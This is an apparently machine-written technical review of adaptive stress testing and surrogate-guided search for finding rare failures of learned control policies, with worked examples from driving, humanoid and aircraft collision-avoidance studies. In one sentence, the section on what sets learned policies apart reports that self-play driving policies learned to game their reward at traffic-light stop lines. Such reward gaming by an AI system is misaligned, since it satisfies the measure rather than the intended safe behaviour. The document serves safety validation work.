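# Adaptive stress testing and surrogate-guided search for rare failures of learned control policies

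## Why rare failures of a learned policy are hard to find

Adaptive stress testing and surrogate-guided search are two families of methods for finding the rare situations in which a learned control policy fails. A control policy turns observations, such as camera images and speed readings, into actions, such as steering and braking commands. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and it gets this mapping from training rather than from hand-written code. Researchers have trained such policies to drive simulated cars and to keep simulated humanoid robots upright. A good policy may fail so rarely that ordinary testing never reveals a failure, and its developers may wrongly conclude that it is safe.

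### Episodes, configurations and disturbances

Most testing happens in a simulator, because real trials are slow and a failure in one can hurt somebody. The tester freezes the policy under test and runs it in episodes, each a single run from start to finish, such as one drive along a track. An episode counts as a failure if it violates a safety property. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. Every safety property requires that some bad event never happen, so one recorded episode containing that event is enough to refute the property.

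How an episode goes depends on two kinds of input, the configuration and the disturbances. The configuration is everything the tester sets before the episode starts. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), it is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers, in the driving experiments and the robot's starting pose in the humanoid experiments. Disturbances are random influences during the episode, such as sensor noise, a gust of wind or another driver's lane change.

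The tester partly decides what counts as configuration and what counts as disturbance. For example, the configuration could set a pedestrian's path across the road in advance, or the path could be a sequence of small disturbances. Uesato and colleagues let the tester choose the configuration and leave everything else to chance. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, instead search over the disturbances from a given starting state.

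A disturbance model is a probability distribution that says how likely each disturbance is in operation. Experts write it down, or somebody fits it to recorded data. Without one, a list of failures is of limited use, because in many domains, as Lee and colleagues put it, failures "can almost always be reached". An oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment, and no policy, however good, avoids the crash. The disturbance model gives that swerve a tiny probability and so keeps it apart from accidents that might plausibly happen. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next. A whole sequence $x = (x_0, \dots, x_T)$ then has a likelihood equal to the product of its steps, where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at step $t$:

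$$p(x) = \prod_{t=0}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

There are too many possible disturbance sequences to try them all. Even an episode of 50 steps, with ten possible disturbances at each step, has $10^{50}$ of them.

Most episodes pass, and a bare pass tells a search very little about where to look next. Testers therefore often define a miss distance, a number saying how close an episode came to failing. For a car it may simply be the smallest gap between the car and anything it could have hit. For the aircraft rule above, with horizontal separation $d_h$ and vertical separation $d_v$ in feet, a standard recipe from temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time) gives

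$$\min_t \; \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

The miss distance is positive as long as the aircraft keep the required separation in at least one direction, and negative when they breach both limits at once. Two aircraft that are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically at their closest point score 30. In Lee and colleagues' experience, a good miss distance can greatly speed up a search. A poorly chosen one can mislead it, and Corso and colleagues warn that large quantities, such as horizontal distances of thousands of feet, can outweigh the rest of the score.

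### Three tasks, three different guarantees

"Finding rare failures" can mean three things. Let $c$ be the configuration, $x$ the sequence of disturbances, $f(c,x)$ the resulting episode, and $\psi$ the set of episodes that satisfy the safety property. The definitions below are from Corso and colleagues, with the configuration written separately.

Falsification means finding any failure at all:

$$\text{find } (c,x) \ \text{ such that } \ f(c,x) \notin \psi.$$

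Most-likely-failure analysis means finding the failure to which the operating distribution gives the highest likelihood:

$$\arg\max_{c,\,x} \; p(c,x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(c,x) \notin \psi.$$

Failure probability estimation means working out how often the policy would fail in operation. Here $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for an episode that fails and 0 for one that passes, and the average runs over the operating distribution:

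$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(c,x) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

Some results from one task also apply to another. Finding the most likely failure also falsifies the policy, since any failure does. If the configurations and disturbances come from a finite list, the probability of that failure is also a lower bound on $P_{\text{fail}}$.

The total probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose that a policy can fail through one particular sequence of events with probability $10^{-6}$, and through any of 10,000 other sequences with probability $10^{-7}$ each. A perfect search for the most likely failure returns only the first sequence. The others have a combined probability of $10^{-3}$, a thousand times as high, and they might all be variants of one fault that the search does not reveal. An engineer who repaired only what the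 search found would remove about 0.1% of the risk.

Falsification provides little evidence about failure rates. A counterexample shows only that $P_{\text{fail}}$ is above zero, and a search that finds no failures shows nothing unless the tester knows how thorough it was. Estimating the failure rate, however, may not reveal how the policy fails. A tester may establish that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes without seeing it fail. That result is good news for a regulator but doesn't help the engineer who has to fix the remaining fault.

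Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference between finding one failure and estimating the failure probability to coverage, the extent to which a search reaches every kind of failure. Finding one failure requires almost no coverage, but estimating the probability efficiently requires a lot, because an estimate that misses a whole kind of failure will usually be too low, and the error may not be detectable from the results.

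### What plain Monte Carlo costs

Plain Monte Carlo is the obvious starting point. The tester draws configurations and disturbances from the operating distribution, runs the policy and counts the failures. The method needs no miss distance and makes no assumption about how the policy works inside, so its statistics are as valid for a neural network as for a thermostat. However, it needs a large number of runs to find rare failures.

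If episodes are independent and each fails with probability $p = P_{\text{fail}}$, the first failure occurs after $1/p$ episodes on average. The chance that $N$ episodes all pass is $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-pN}$ for small $p$. With $N = 3/p$, that chance is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. As a working rule, then, about $3/p$ episodes without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$.

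Suppose a policy fails once in 100,000 episodes, and each episode takes 30 seconds to simulate on one machine. Human drivers in the United States have about one police-reported crash per 800,000 km, according to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which is the same failure rate if an episode covers 8 km of road. In San Francisco, where driving is harder, the rate is one crash every 24,800 km, or one in 3,100 such episodes.

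| Episodes run | Time on one machine | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 hours | 99% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 days | 90% |
| 100,000 | 35 days | 37% |
| 300,000 | 104 days | 5% |

Testing the policy over a long weekend will almost certainly reveal no failures. The average wait for a first failure is 35 days, and more than a third of tests that long would still find none.

Even a policy three times as reliable as the standard demands, with one failure in 300,000 episodes, would fail at least once in 63% of these 104-day tests, and the tester would then have to run more episodes to clear it. Measuring the failure rate takes longer still. The relative error of the Monte Carlo estimate is about $1/\sqrt{pN}$, so reducing it to 10% takes around a hundred observed failures. That is 10 million episodes, or nine and a half years on the one machine. Importance sampling, which draws episodes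 from a distribution that favours failures and then reweights the results, can reduce the number of episodes, but it relies on conditions that plain Monte Carlo does not need.

Episodes are independent, so they can run in parallel. A thousand machines would finish the 104-day test in two and a half hours, which may well be sensible for a fast simulator and a failure rate of this size. But the total computation grows in proportion to $1/p$, and at one failure in 100 million episodes the same test takes 285 machine-years. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the $3/p$ rule, that company needs some 300 million miles without an accident before it can be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying. Even much more frequent failures can exceed the usual budget of episodes. One humanoid policy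 in the same study fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and a 95% chance of seeing even one fall required more episodes than the policy's entire training.

### Black boxes and the reach of proof

Adaptive stress testing and surrogate-guided search both treat the policy under test as a black box. The tester gives it inputs and observes its outputs, but does not reason about what happens in between. Sometimes the tester has no choice, as when Lee and colleagues tested a prototype aircraft collision avoidance system that they received as a compiled program with a hidden internal state. The owner of a neural network can inspect every weight, but a large network is still a black box by Corso and colleagues' definition, which covers systems whose model is unknown and systems too complex to reason about explicitly.

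The alternative is formal proof, which must bound every state that the policy and its surroundings could reach together. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) reports that errors in these bounds compound from step to step, that most successes concern small simulated systems, and that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) compared six tools, including their own, on benchmark systems with 2 to 12 state variables. Their tool did best, certifying six of the eight specifications that hold, but none of the tools could determine whether the quadrotor met its specification.

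Simulation has much looser requirements than formal proof. It needs only a way to sample the next state, so it works with networks of any size and with environments that can't be written as equations a prover would accept. But the tester gives up completeness. Unlike a proof, which covers every episode in its model, a search covers only the episodes it ran, plus whatever a further argument lets the tester infer about the rest.

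### What sets a learned policy apart

Black-box testing is older than learned control, and much of what follows applies in theory to any controller. But four properties of learned policies change the problem, and three of them make it harder.

A tester can read a hand-written controller, see that it treats a wet road as a special case, and write a test for wet roads, but a learned network has no such list of cases to read. The driving policies in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) learned by driving among copies of themselves, with no human driving data. They ended up disregarding stop signs, relying too heavily on other cars to cooperate, and gaming the reward at traffic-light stop lines. None of this behavior was written in code, so a code review could not have caught it. These faults were common enough to show up in an ordinary evaluation, but a rare fault that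 arose the same way would be much harder to see, and reading the code would not reveal it either.

A network may also behave very differently on two inputs that look much alike. Manganaris and colleagues list vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the well-known weaknesses of learned robot policies. These inputs, often only slightly altered, make a network go badly wrong. A hand-written controller can also change its behaviour abruptly where the code has a threshold, but a reader can find the threshold and test both sides of it. In a network, an abrupt change could occur anywhere. Passing on two neighbouring configurations is therefore weaker evidence that the policy will pass on one between them, and the miss distance is a less reliable guide to how close the policy is to failing. A car that clears every obstacle by twenty metres may be one small change of input away from a crash, while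 another that regularly passes within half a metre may be in no danger. How often real policies behave like this has to be measured, and it varies with the policy and the task.

A learned policy's training history helps the tester. The policy failed many times during training, and somebody may have recorded the situations in which it failed. A hand-written controller seldom has a comparable record. Uesato and colleagues build their method on these records, assuming that early versions of a policy fail in ways related to how the final version fails.

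Developers also retrain policies often, and each round can shift all the weights at once, so test results strictly apply only to the old version. Uesato and colleagues ran 50 versions of a humanoid policy, spaced evenly over the later course of its training, for 160,000 episodes each. Reliability went up and down as training continued, and the final version was not a safe choice. The check took 231 days of processor time, with a simulator far quicker than the one in the example above. Two of the 50 versions never fell, but under the $3/p$ rule that supports only a failure rate below about one in 53,000 for each. A team that retrains every month cannot spend 104 days testing each version, so it needs a method fast enough to repeat.

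### Two ways to search

In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm called the adversary chooses a disturbance at each step of an episode and receives a reward for causing a failure through likely disturbances. It searches for the most likely failure, learning from each episode how to choose more harmful disturbances in the next.

Surrogate-guided search trains a fast model, called a surrogate, to predict whether the policy will fail, and runs the simulator on the episodes that the surrogate flags as dangerous. Uesato and colleagues train their surrogate on the policy's training history. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead tests the finished system and refits the surrogate as results come in.

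The choice between adaptive stress testing and surrogate-guided search depends on whether a limited number of simulator runs is more useful for steering an episode towards failure one step at a time or for predicting which episodes are worth running.

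## Adaptive stress testing: an adversary that acts step by step

### The case for the likely failure

Control policies often fail through a series of small events. A car overestimates the gap to a stopped lorry, brakes a little late, overestimates the gap again and hits the lorry, although it could have recovered from any one of these errors alone. Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for such a series by letting an adversary choose the disturbances one step at a time. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to test a system that warns pilots of impending mid-air collisions. Researchers have since applied it to flight management software, self-driving cars and large language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025).

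Adaptive stress testing searches step by step to avoid repeating work. If two aircraft are already closing on each other ten seconds into an episode, the search can try many continuations of that opening without having to rediscover it each time. A general-purpose optimiser treats all the disturbances of an episode as one long list of numbers, runs the whole list, gets one score and proposes another list. Lee and colleagues object that this ignores the sequential structure of the problem, and they object to importance sampling for the same reason.

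An adversary that can apply any disturbance can make almost any system fail, so Lee and colleagues look for the failure that is most likely under the disturbance model. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for this choice. The probability of that failure is an upper bound on the probability of any single failure, and developers can repair the weakness it exposes. Koren and colleagues also concede that AST "is not a silver bullet", because it needs accurate models of every actor in the scene and the search may settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

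### The decision problem and its reward

AST casts the search as a Markov decision process, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Here the learner is the adversary, and its action at step $t$ is the disturbance $x_t$, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The state $s_t$ covers everything in the simulator, including any memory inside the policy under test. In the transition to $s_{t+1}$, the policy observes the disturbed scene and acts, and the simulator advances one step. The frozen policy is therefore part of the adversary's environment. The disturbances are the simulator's only source of randomness, so the same initial state and disturbances always produce the same episode.

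After each step, the simulator has to return how likely the disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred and whether the episode is over, along with the miss distance if the tester has defined one. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* that black-box testers therefore don't need to see inside the system under test, but may need access to the probabilities in the environment around it.

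Lee and colleagues turn these reports into a reward with three parts:

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the episode ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the episode ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

The adversary receives a bonus $R_E \ge 0$ for causing a failure. If the episode ends safely, it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance $d$, so the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for a wide one. At each step, it also receives the log-likelihood of the disturbance it chooses, which is lower for less likely disturbances.

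The logarithm is there because reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the likelihood of a path is a product. Taking logs turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t) = \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. Lee and colleagues credit the logarithm's "convexity" for this, but the logarithm is concave, and its curvature is irrelevant here. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, but they don't, because every step has to count equally in the sum.

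### How large the bonus has to be

The reward should put failure first and likelihood second, and whether it does so depends on the numbers. Write $L(x)$ for the sum of the log-likelihoods along a path $x$. A failing path earns $L(x) + R_E$ in total, and a safe path $y$ earns $L(y) - d(y)$. The adversary's best option is a failure only if

$$\max_{x \text{ fails}} L(x) + R_E \;>\; \max_{y \text{ passes}} \big[ L(y) - d(y) \big].$$

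For a good policy, the most likely paths are safe, so failing paths get a lower likelihood score, and the bonus and the miss distance have to offset the difference.

Suppose a car takes four readings of the gap to an obstacle as it brakes. Each reading has an independent error that follows the standard normal distribution, and a positive error makes the gap look longer than it is. The car hits the obstacle if the four errors add up to 8 or more. Their sum has a standard deviation of 2, so a collision requires a sum at least four standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of about 3.2 in 100,000. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 32,000 episodes, on average, to produce one collision.

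Apart from a constant that is the same for every path, the log-likelihood of the four errors is

$$L(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2 + x_4^2).$$

Because the errors are squared, one large error lowers the score more than several smaller errors with the same total. The most likely way to reach a total of 8, and so cause a collision, is therefore four moderately bad readings in a row, each with an error of 2. That path scores −8. One error of 8 and three perfect readings would score −32, which makes that path $e^{24}$ times, or about 26 billion times, less likely.

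Now let the miss distance be 8 minus the sum of the errors. A safe path whose errors add up to $S$, again spread evenly, scores $-S^2/8$ for likelihood and loses a further $8 - S$ at the end.

| Sum of the errors | Log-likelihood | Total reward, miss distance 8 − S | Total reward, miss distance (8 − S)/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −8 | −0.8 |
| 0.4 | −0.02 | −7.62 | −0.78 |
| 4 | −2 | −6 | −2.4 |
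| 6 | −4.5 | −6.5 | −4.7 |
| 8 (collision) | −8 | −8 + bonus | −8 + bonus |

With the first miss distance, the best safe path scores −6, so the bonus must exceed 2. Without a bonus, the adversary would learn to add an error of 1 at each step and leave the car well short of the obstacle. Dividing the miss distance by ten, as a change of units might do, raises the required bonus to about 7.2, and the best safe path then has almost no disturbance. In general, multiplying the miss distance by $c$ means the bonus must exceed $2(2-c)^2$ when $c$ is below 2. When $c$ is 2 or more, failure is the best outcome for the adversary even without a bonus.

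This matters in practice because testers generally set the bonus to 0, as Moss, Lee and colleagues report. A bonus of 0 works only if the miss distance is large compared with the log-likelihoods, which was probably true in the aircraft experiments of Lee and colleagues. Two aircraft that avoid a near collision are always at least 100 feet apart, so if the miss distance is in feet, a safe path would have to be more than $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$, times as likely as a failing one to get a higher reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer use a more dependable method, giving a failure 0 and subtracting a large constant from every safe episode, which has the same effect as a large bonus. Their constant is 10,000 for a neural network that balances a pole on a cart and 100,000 for a car at a pedestrian crossing.

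A bonus that is too large doesn't change how failing paths rank against each other, since each receives the same amount. A bonus that is too small can cause the search to discard a failure it has already found, because the published algorithm keeps only the path with the highest total reward, so it helps to save every failing episode separately.

### What "most likely" means for continuous disturbances

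Sensor errors and accelerations vary continuously, so any exact sequence of them has probability zero. In such cases, AST maximises a probability density, the probability per unit of volume around a path. The "most likely failure" is the failing path with the highest density.

Few failures may closely resemble the peak. In the braking example, the peak lies at four errors of 2, but only about 5% of collisions have every error within 0.5 of that value. The peak is still a fair guide there because the failures form a single region and cluster around it. When there are several regions, the peak can lie in one that contains few of the failures. Suppose that a policy fails when a disturbance falls in a narrow band 0.01 wide, where the density is 0.001, or in a broad band 1 wide, where the density is 0.0001. The narrow band has the higher density but a total probability of only 1 in 100,000, compared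 with 1 in 10,000 for the broad band. A perfect search would return a failure in the narrow band, although about ten of every eleven failures in operation would come from the broad one.

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) and *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) both observe that methods of this kind tend to converge to a single failure, and propose sampling from the whole distribution of failures instead. The upper bound that Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer claim therefore limits only the probability density of any other single path, not the total probability of failure.

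Densities also depend on the units. Recording a sensor error in centimetres instead of metres divides the density by 100 at every step. This doesn't affect the ranking of two paths of equal length. But a failure ends the episode, so the likelihood of a quick failure is a product of fewer densities than that of a slow one, and a change of units can reverse their order.

The ranking depends just as much on the disturbance model. If a badly calibrated sensor gave all four readings in the braking example the same error, the collision probability would be 2.3% instead of 0.0032%. An adversary using a model with independent errors would still find the right failure, four readings that are each off by 2, but the tester would think it about 700 times rarer than it is.

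### Tree search with random seeds

Lee and colleagues could not read the hidden state of the program they tested, or save and restore it, and most search methods need to do one or the other. Their adversary therefore picks a seed for the simulator's random number generator at each step, instead of a disturbance. The seed is a number that fixes the generator's output, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. A list of seeds identifies a state without revealing it, so the search can return to that state by resetting the simulator and replaying the list. This works only if all the randomness, including any inside the policy under test, comes from the seeded generator.

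The search itself is a version of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It grows a tree whose root is the starting state, whose branches are seeds and whose nodes are the states those seeds lead to. Each iteration runs one complete episode:

1. At each node the search either draws a new seed or reuses an old one. It draws a new one as long as the number of seeds already tried there is below $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ counts the visits to the node. Otherwise it takes the old seed with the highest value of $Q + c\sqrt{\log N / n}$, where $Q$ is the average total reward that followed this seed in earlier episodes, $n$ is the number of times the search has chosen it, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours seeds it has seldom tried.
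2. On reaching a state that is not yet in the tree, the search adds a node for it.
3. From there to the end of the episode it picks seeds at random. This part, the rollout, amounts to plain Monte Carlo from the new state onwards.
4. The rewards of the finished episode then update $Q$ for each seed that the search chose inside the tree.

The limit on new seeds in the first stage is called progressive widening. It is needed because the supply of seeds is practically endless, and a search that always tried a new one would never visit any branch often enough to estimate how promising it was. Lee and colleagues set $k$ to 0.5 and $\alpha$ to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds at a node after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

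With those settings, the tree must also be shallow. After 2,000 iterations the 320 seeds at the root have had about six visits each on average, and a node with six visits has at most three branches of its own. Except along the few branches where it concentrates, the search has optimised only the first few steps of a 50-step episode, and the rest are still random. The best path is therefore likely to turn up in a rollout, which the tree doesn't record, so the algorithm keeps a separate copy of the seeds that produced the highest total reward so far. It returns those seeds at the end, and an engineer can use them to replay the failure exactly.

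Neighboring seeds, such as 4,001 and 4,002, also produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't make small improvements to a good disturbance and can only draw a new one. Tree search of this kind converges on the best path as the number of iterations grows without limit, but 2,000 iterations are far from that limit.

The number of simulator steps is easy to predict because it grows in proportion to the number of iterations. When each run of the system is slow, the search can run it less often. Moss, Lee and colleagues tested software that computes an aircraft's whole trajectory from a complete flight plan. Their search chose waypoints one after another and ran the software only once per episode, at the end.

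### A neural network as the adversary

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2018) replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning. Its adversary is a neural network that receives the simulator's state and outputs the mean of a normal distribution, from which it draws the next disturbance. After each batch of episodes, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make disturbances that led to high rewards more likely. Unlike an adversary that chooses seeds, this one can make a disturbance slightly larger or smaller and apply what it learned in one state to similar states.

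The test case is a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. For each pedestrian, the adversary controls six numbers per step: two components of acceleration, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. The driver is a hand-written model that brakes for pedestrians in the road and ignores anyone still on the pavement. Koren and colleagues counted simulator steps. They multiplied the average over 100 tree searches by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. The table also gives the average for a single search.

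| Scenario | Tree search, steps as reported | Tree search, steps per search | Deep learning, steps | Reward, tree search | Reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting 2 m further back | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

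Koren and colleagues conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search needs. Their figures support this for the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needs 43%. If tree search's step count is not multiplied by 100, the network needs about 6 times and 16 times fewer steps in the first and third scenarios, but about 43 times as many as a single tree search to find a collision in the second. In that scenario, the pedestrian walks into the car's path with almost no steering. A plausible explanation is that training a network takes many steps even when a failure is easy to reach, but saves steps overall when reaching the failure takes substantial steering.

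The network earns higher rewards than tree search in all three scenarios, mainly because tree search uses one seed to set every disturbance at once. It cannot keep a useful acceleration and drop the sensor noise that came with it, so small errors accumulate over the episode. When Koren and colleagues recalculated the first scenario with the noise set to zero, tree search's reward rose from −131 to −71, close to the network's −62.

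The rewards in the table are not log-likelihoods, so they are weaker evidence than they appear that the network also finds more *likely* failures. Each step reduces the adversary's reward by $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance lies from the average in units of its usual spread. In the braking example, $M$ is the size of the error. Four errors of 2 reduce the reward by $4 \log 3$, or 4.4, while a single error of 8 reduces it by $\log 9$, or 2.2. The single error would therefore score higher, although it is 26 billion times less likely than the four smaller ones. In the 2020 formulation, Koren and colleagues recommend a reward proportional to the log-probability, which avoids this problem. The training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so a disturbance at step 100 counts for about 37% as much as one at the start.

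Only the collision in the second scenario exposes a fault in the driver model, which neglects people about to step off the pavement. In the first and third scenarios, a pedestrian turns towards the car. Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for these collisions and see nothing in them to help a designer improve the car. Favouring likely failures was meant to exclude those that no policy could avoid, but it did not do so in these two scenarios. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

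The first network needed the simulator's state as input and had to be retrained for every starting situation. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both requirements by using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, and giving it only its own previous disturbance and the starting situation. They described that situation with five numbers, such as the car's speed and its distance from the crossing, and split the range of each in half to get 32 regions. They ran the older methods, and a recurrent network trained on one start at a time, from the centre of each region.

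| Method | Regions with a collision (of 32) | Average reward of the collisions | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | −193 | −146 |
| First network | 29 | −230 | −139 |
| Recurrent network, one start at a time | 30 | −236 | −126 |
| Recurrent network, all starts, run from the centres | 25 | −148 | −99 |
| Recurrent network, all starts, best in each region | 32 | −134 | −92 |

The network trained on all starts at once found the most likely collisions, as measured by reward, and needed only one training run. Its perfect score in the last row comes from sampling many starts in each region and keeping the best. From the same 32 starts as the other methods, it missed seven collisions, more than either of the other networks. Tree search found the fewest collisions, but their average reward was better than that of the two networks trained on one start at a time. This may be partly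 because tree search missed the hard cases, which would have lowered its average.

Later work has kept the three-part reward and changed what counts as a step. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a ship's collision avoidance system with a recurrent adversary that steers several other ships. They report that earlier adversaries, which set a ship's accelerations at short fixed intervals, could produce jerky courses that no real crew would follow. Their adversary instead picks a waypoint for each ship and can choose the next one only after the ship arrives. Making fewer decisions leads to more believable failures but gives the adversary less freedom to cause them. For example, a previous version of the method, with a single hostile ship, found near misses but no collision.

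### The ACAS X study

Lee and colleagues' main experiment, on the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), remains the fullest account of AST on a system that went into service. ACAS X tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when there is a risk of collision. The United States aviation regulator supplied a prototype during development.

Lee and colleagues drew 100 starting encounters between two aircraft from a statistical model of American airspace, choosing situations likely to lead to trouble. Both aircraft carried ACAS X and had noise-free sensors. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when ACAS X had given them no instruction. Once an instruction came, the simulated pilot ignored it for five seconds, the standard assumption about reaction time, and then followed it exactly, while the adversary kept control of turns and airspeed.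 Each episode lasted up to 50 one-second steps. With a limit of 2,000 iterations per encounter, the search found near collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

Lee and colleagues sorted these near collisions by hand. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the aircraft told to climb started from below the other. In others, one aircraft turned or descended unusually fast, leaving too little time. Some pilots manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it, and some flew level until the last moment and then pulled sharply towards the other aircraft. Most near collisions had more than one cause.

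The investigators report that several of these events are very rare in operation, and that the sudden manoeuvres are rarer than in the model. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it gives an instruction, and a warned pilot is less likely to blunder, but the simulator didn't include the effect of the warnings. Even a genuine failure didn't always call for a change, because making the system step in earlier would prevent some of these cases but also increase the number of alerts.

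The reported likelihoods are probability densities and need the same caution as any others. The altitude crossing has a density of $5.3 \cdot 10^{-18}$ and happens after 36 seconds. An encounter with a fast turn and a steep descent, which Lee and colleagues call operationally very unlikely, has a density of $6.5 \cdot 10^{-17}$, twelve times as high, and happens after 48 seconds. The second density is a product over a dozen more steps than the first, so we cannot tell from these densities which event is more probable.

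A search over encounters between three aircraft was more useful. It found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, with half as many iterations. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same instruction to climb at the same rate and closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The cause was the system's design, in which aircraft coordinate in pairs and each can receive contradictory messages from the other two. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search can find faults that matter.

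With equal computing time, tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, while plain Monte Carlo found none. But both methods had to start from the same 100 encounters, whereas a tester using plain Monte Carlo would normally draw a fresh encounter for every episode. Lee and colleagues also quote results for a later prototype on six million encounters from the same airspace model, with a near-collision rate of 1.7 in 10,000. At that rate, 200,000 fresh encounters, the number of episodes the AST search ran, would include about 35 near collisions. The comparison is rough, since the two setups differ and the search may have passed through many failing episodes in each of its 18 encounters. Still, it suggests that AST's advantage was in finding a likely failure from a given start, not in producing more failures per simulated flight.

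The results for the other 82 encounters are inconclusive. Lee and colleagues write that when a search ends without a near collision, the algorithm may have missed one, or none may have been reachable from that start. If a longer search also found nothing, a miss would be less plausible, but nobody can calculate how much less from the search itself.

ACAS X is also not a learned policy in the sense that matters here, because it isn't a neural network trained by trial and error. As Katz and colleagues explain, its logic is a table that gives a score for each instruction in each situation. Its developers computed the table by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of collision through an explicit model of how aircraft move. Because the system interpolates between neighbouring entries, the scores change gradually between them, which a neural network doesn't guarantee. There is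 also no record of early, clumsy versions failing in training. Other researchers have since compressed the table into neural networks, but AST found the 18 near collisions in the version that uses the table. They show that AST can handle a large closed program with hidden state, but not how well it copes with the abrupt changes of behaviour that a trained network may contain.

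## Surrogates trained on the policy's own history

A policy trained by trial and error, unlike ACAS X, can come with a record of its failures during training. Uesato and colleagues used that record to train a surrogate that predicts which configurations will make the finished policy fail. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same kind and traces the idea to Uesato and colleagues.

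### What the predictor estimates

Uesato and colleagues call their surrogate a failure probability predictor. It estimates the chance that an episode starting from configuration $c$ will fail, given that the disturbances $x$ are still to come:

$$q(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(c,x) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

A simulated humanoid that starts in a slightly twisted pose may fall in one run and recover in the next, so $q(c)$, the probability of failure from configuration $c$, can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of $q(c)$ over the operating distribution of configurations is the overall failure probability $P_{\text{fail}}$. The predictor averages over the disturbances, which an AST adversary would choose, so it can identify a dangerous pose but not the push that makes the robot fall.

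Rare failures make it hard to train such a predictor in the obvious way, by running the finished policy on many configurations, recording which episodes fail and fitting a classifier to the results. If the policy fails once in 110,000 episodes, a million episodes would give the classifier about nine failures to learn from. A tester who could run a million episodes would already have found a failure without a surrogate.

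### Learning from weaker versions

The solution is to use failures from earlier versions of the policy. Uesato and colleagues call this a continuation approach, after the technique in numerical optimisation of solving an easy version of a problem first and moving gradually towards the hard one. Each training episode $i$ supplies a configuration $c_i$, the stage of training $t_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A neural network $\hat q(c,t)$ learns to predict the outcome from the configuration and the stage. To test the finished policy, the tester sets $t$ to the final stage and uses the network to predict outcomes for new configurations. Collecting the data requires no further episodes, because it comes from those already run to train the policy.

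Uesato and colleagues left out data from the earliest part of training. A humanoid that cannot yet stand falls from every pose, so its falls do not show which poses are difficult. Useful versions of the policy fail often enough to supply examples but already handle most configurations.

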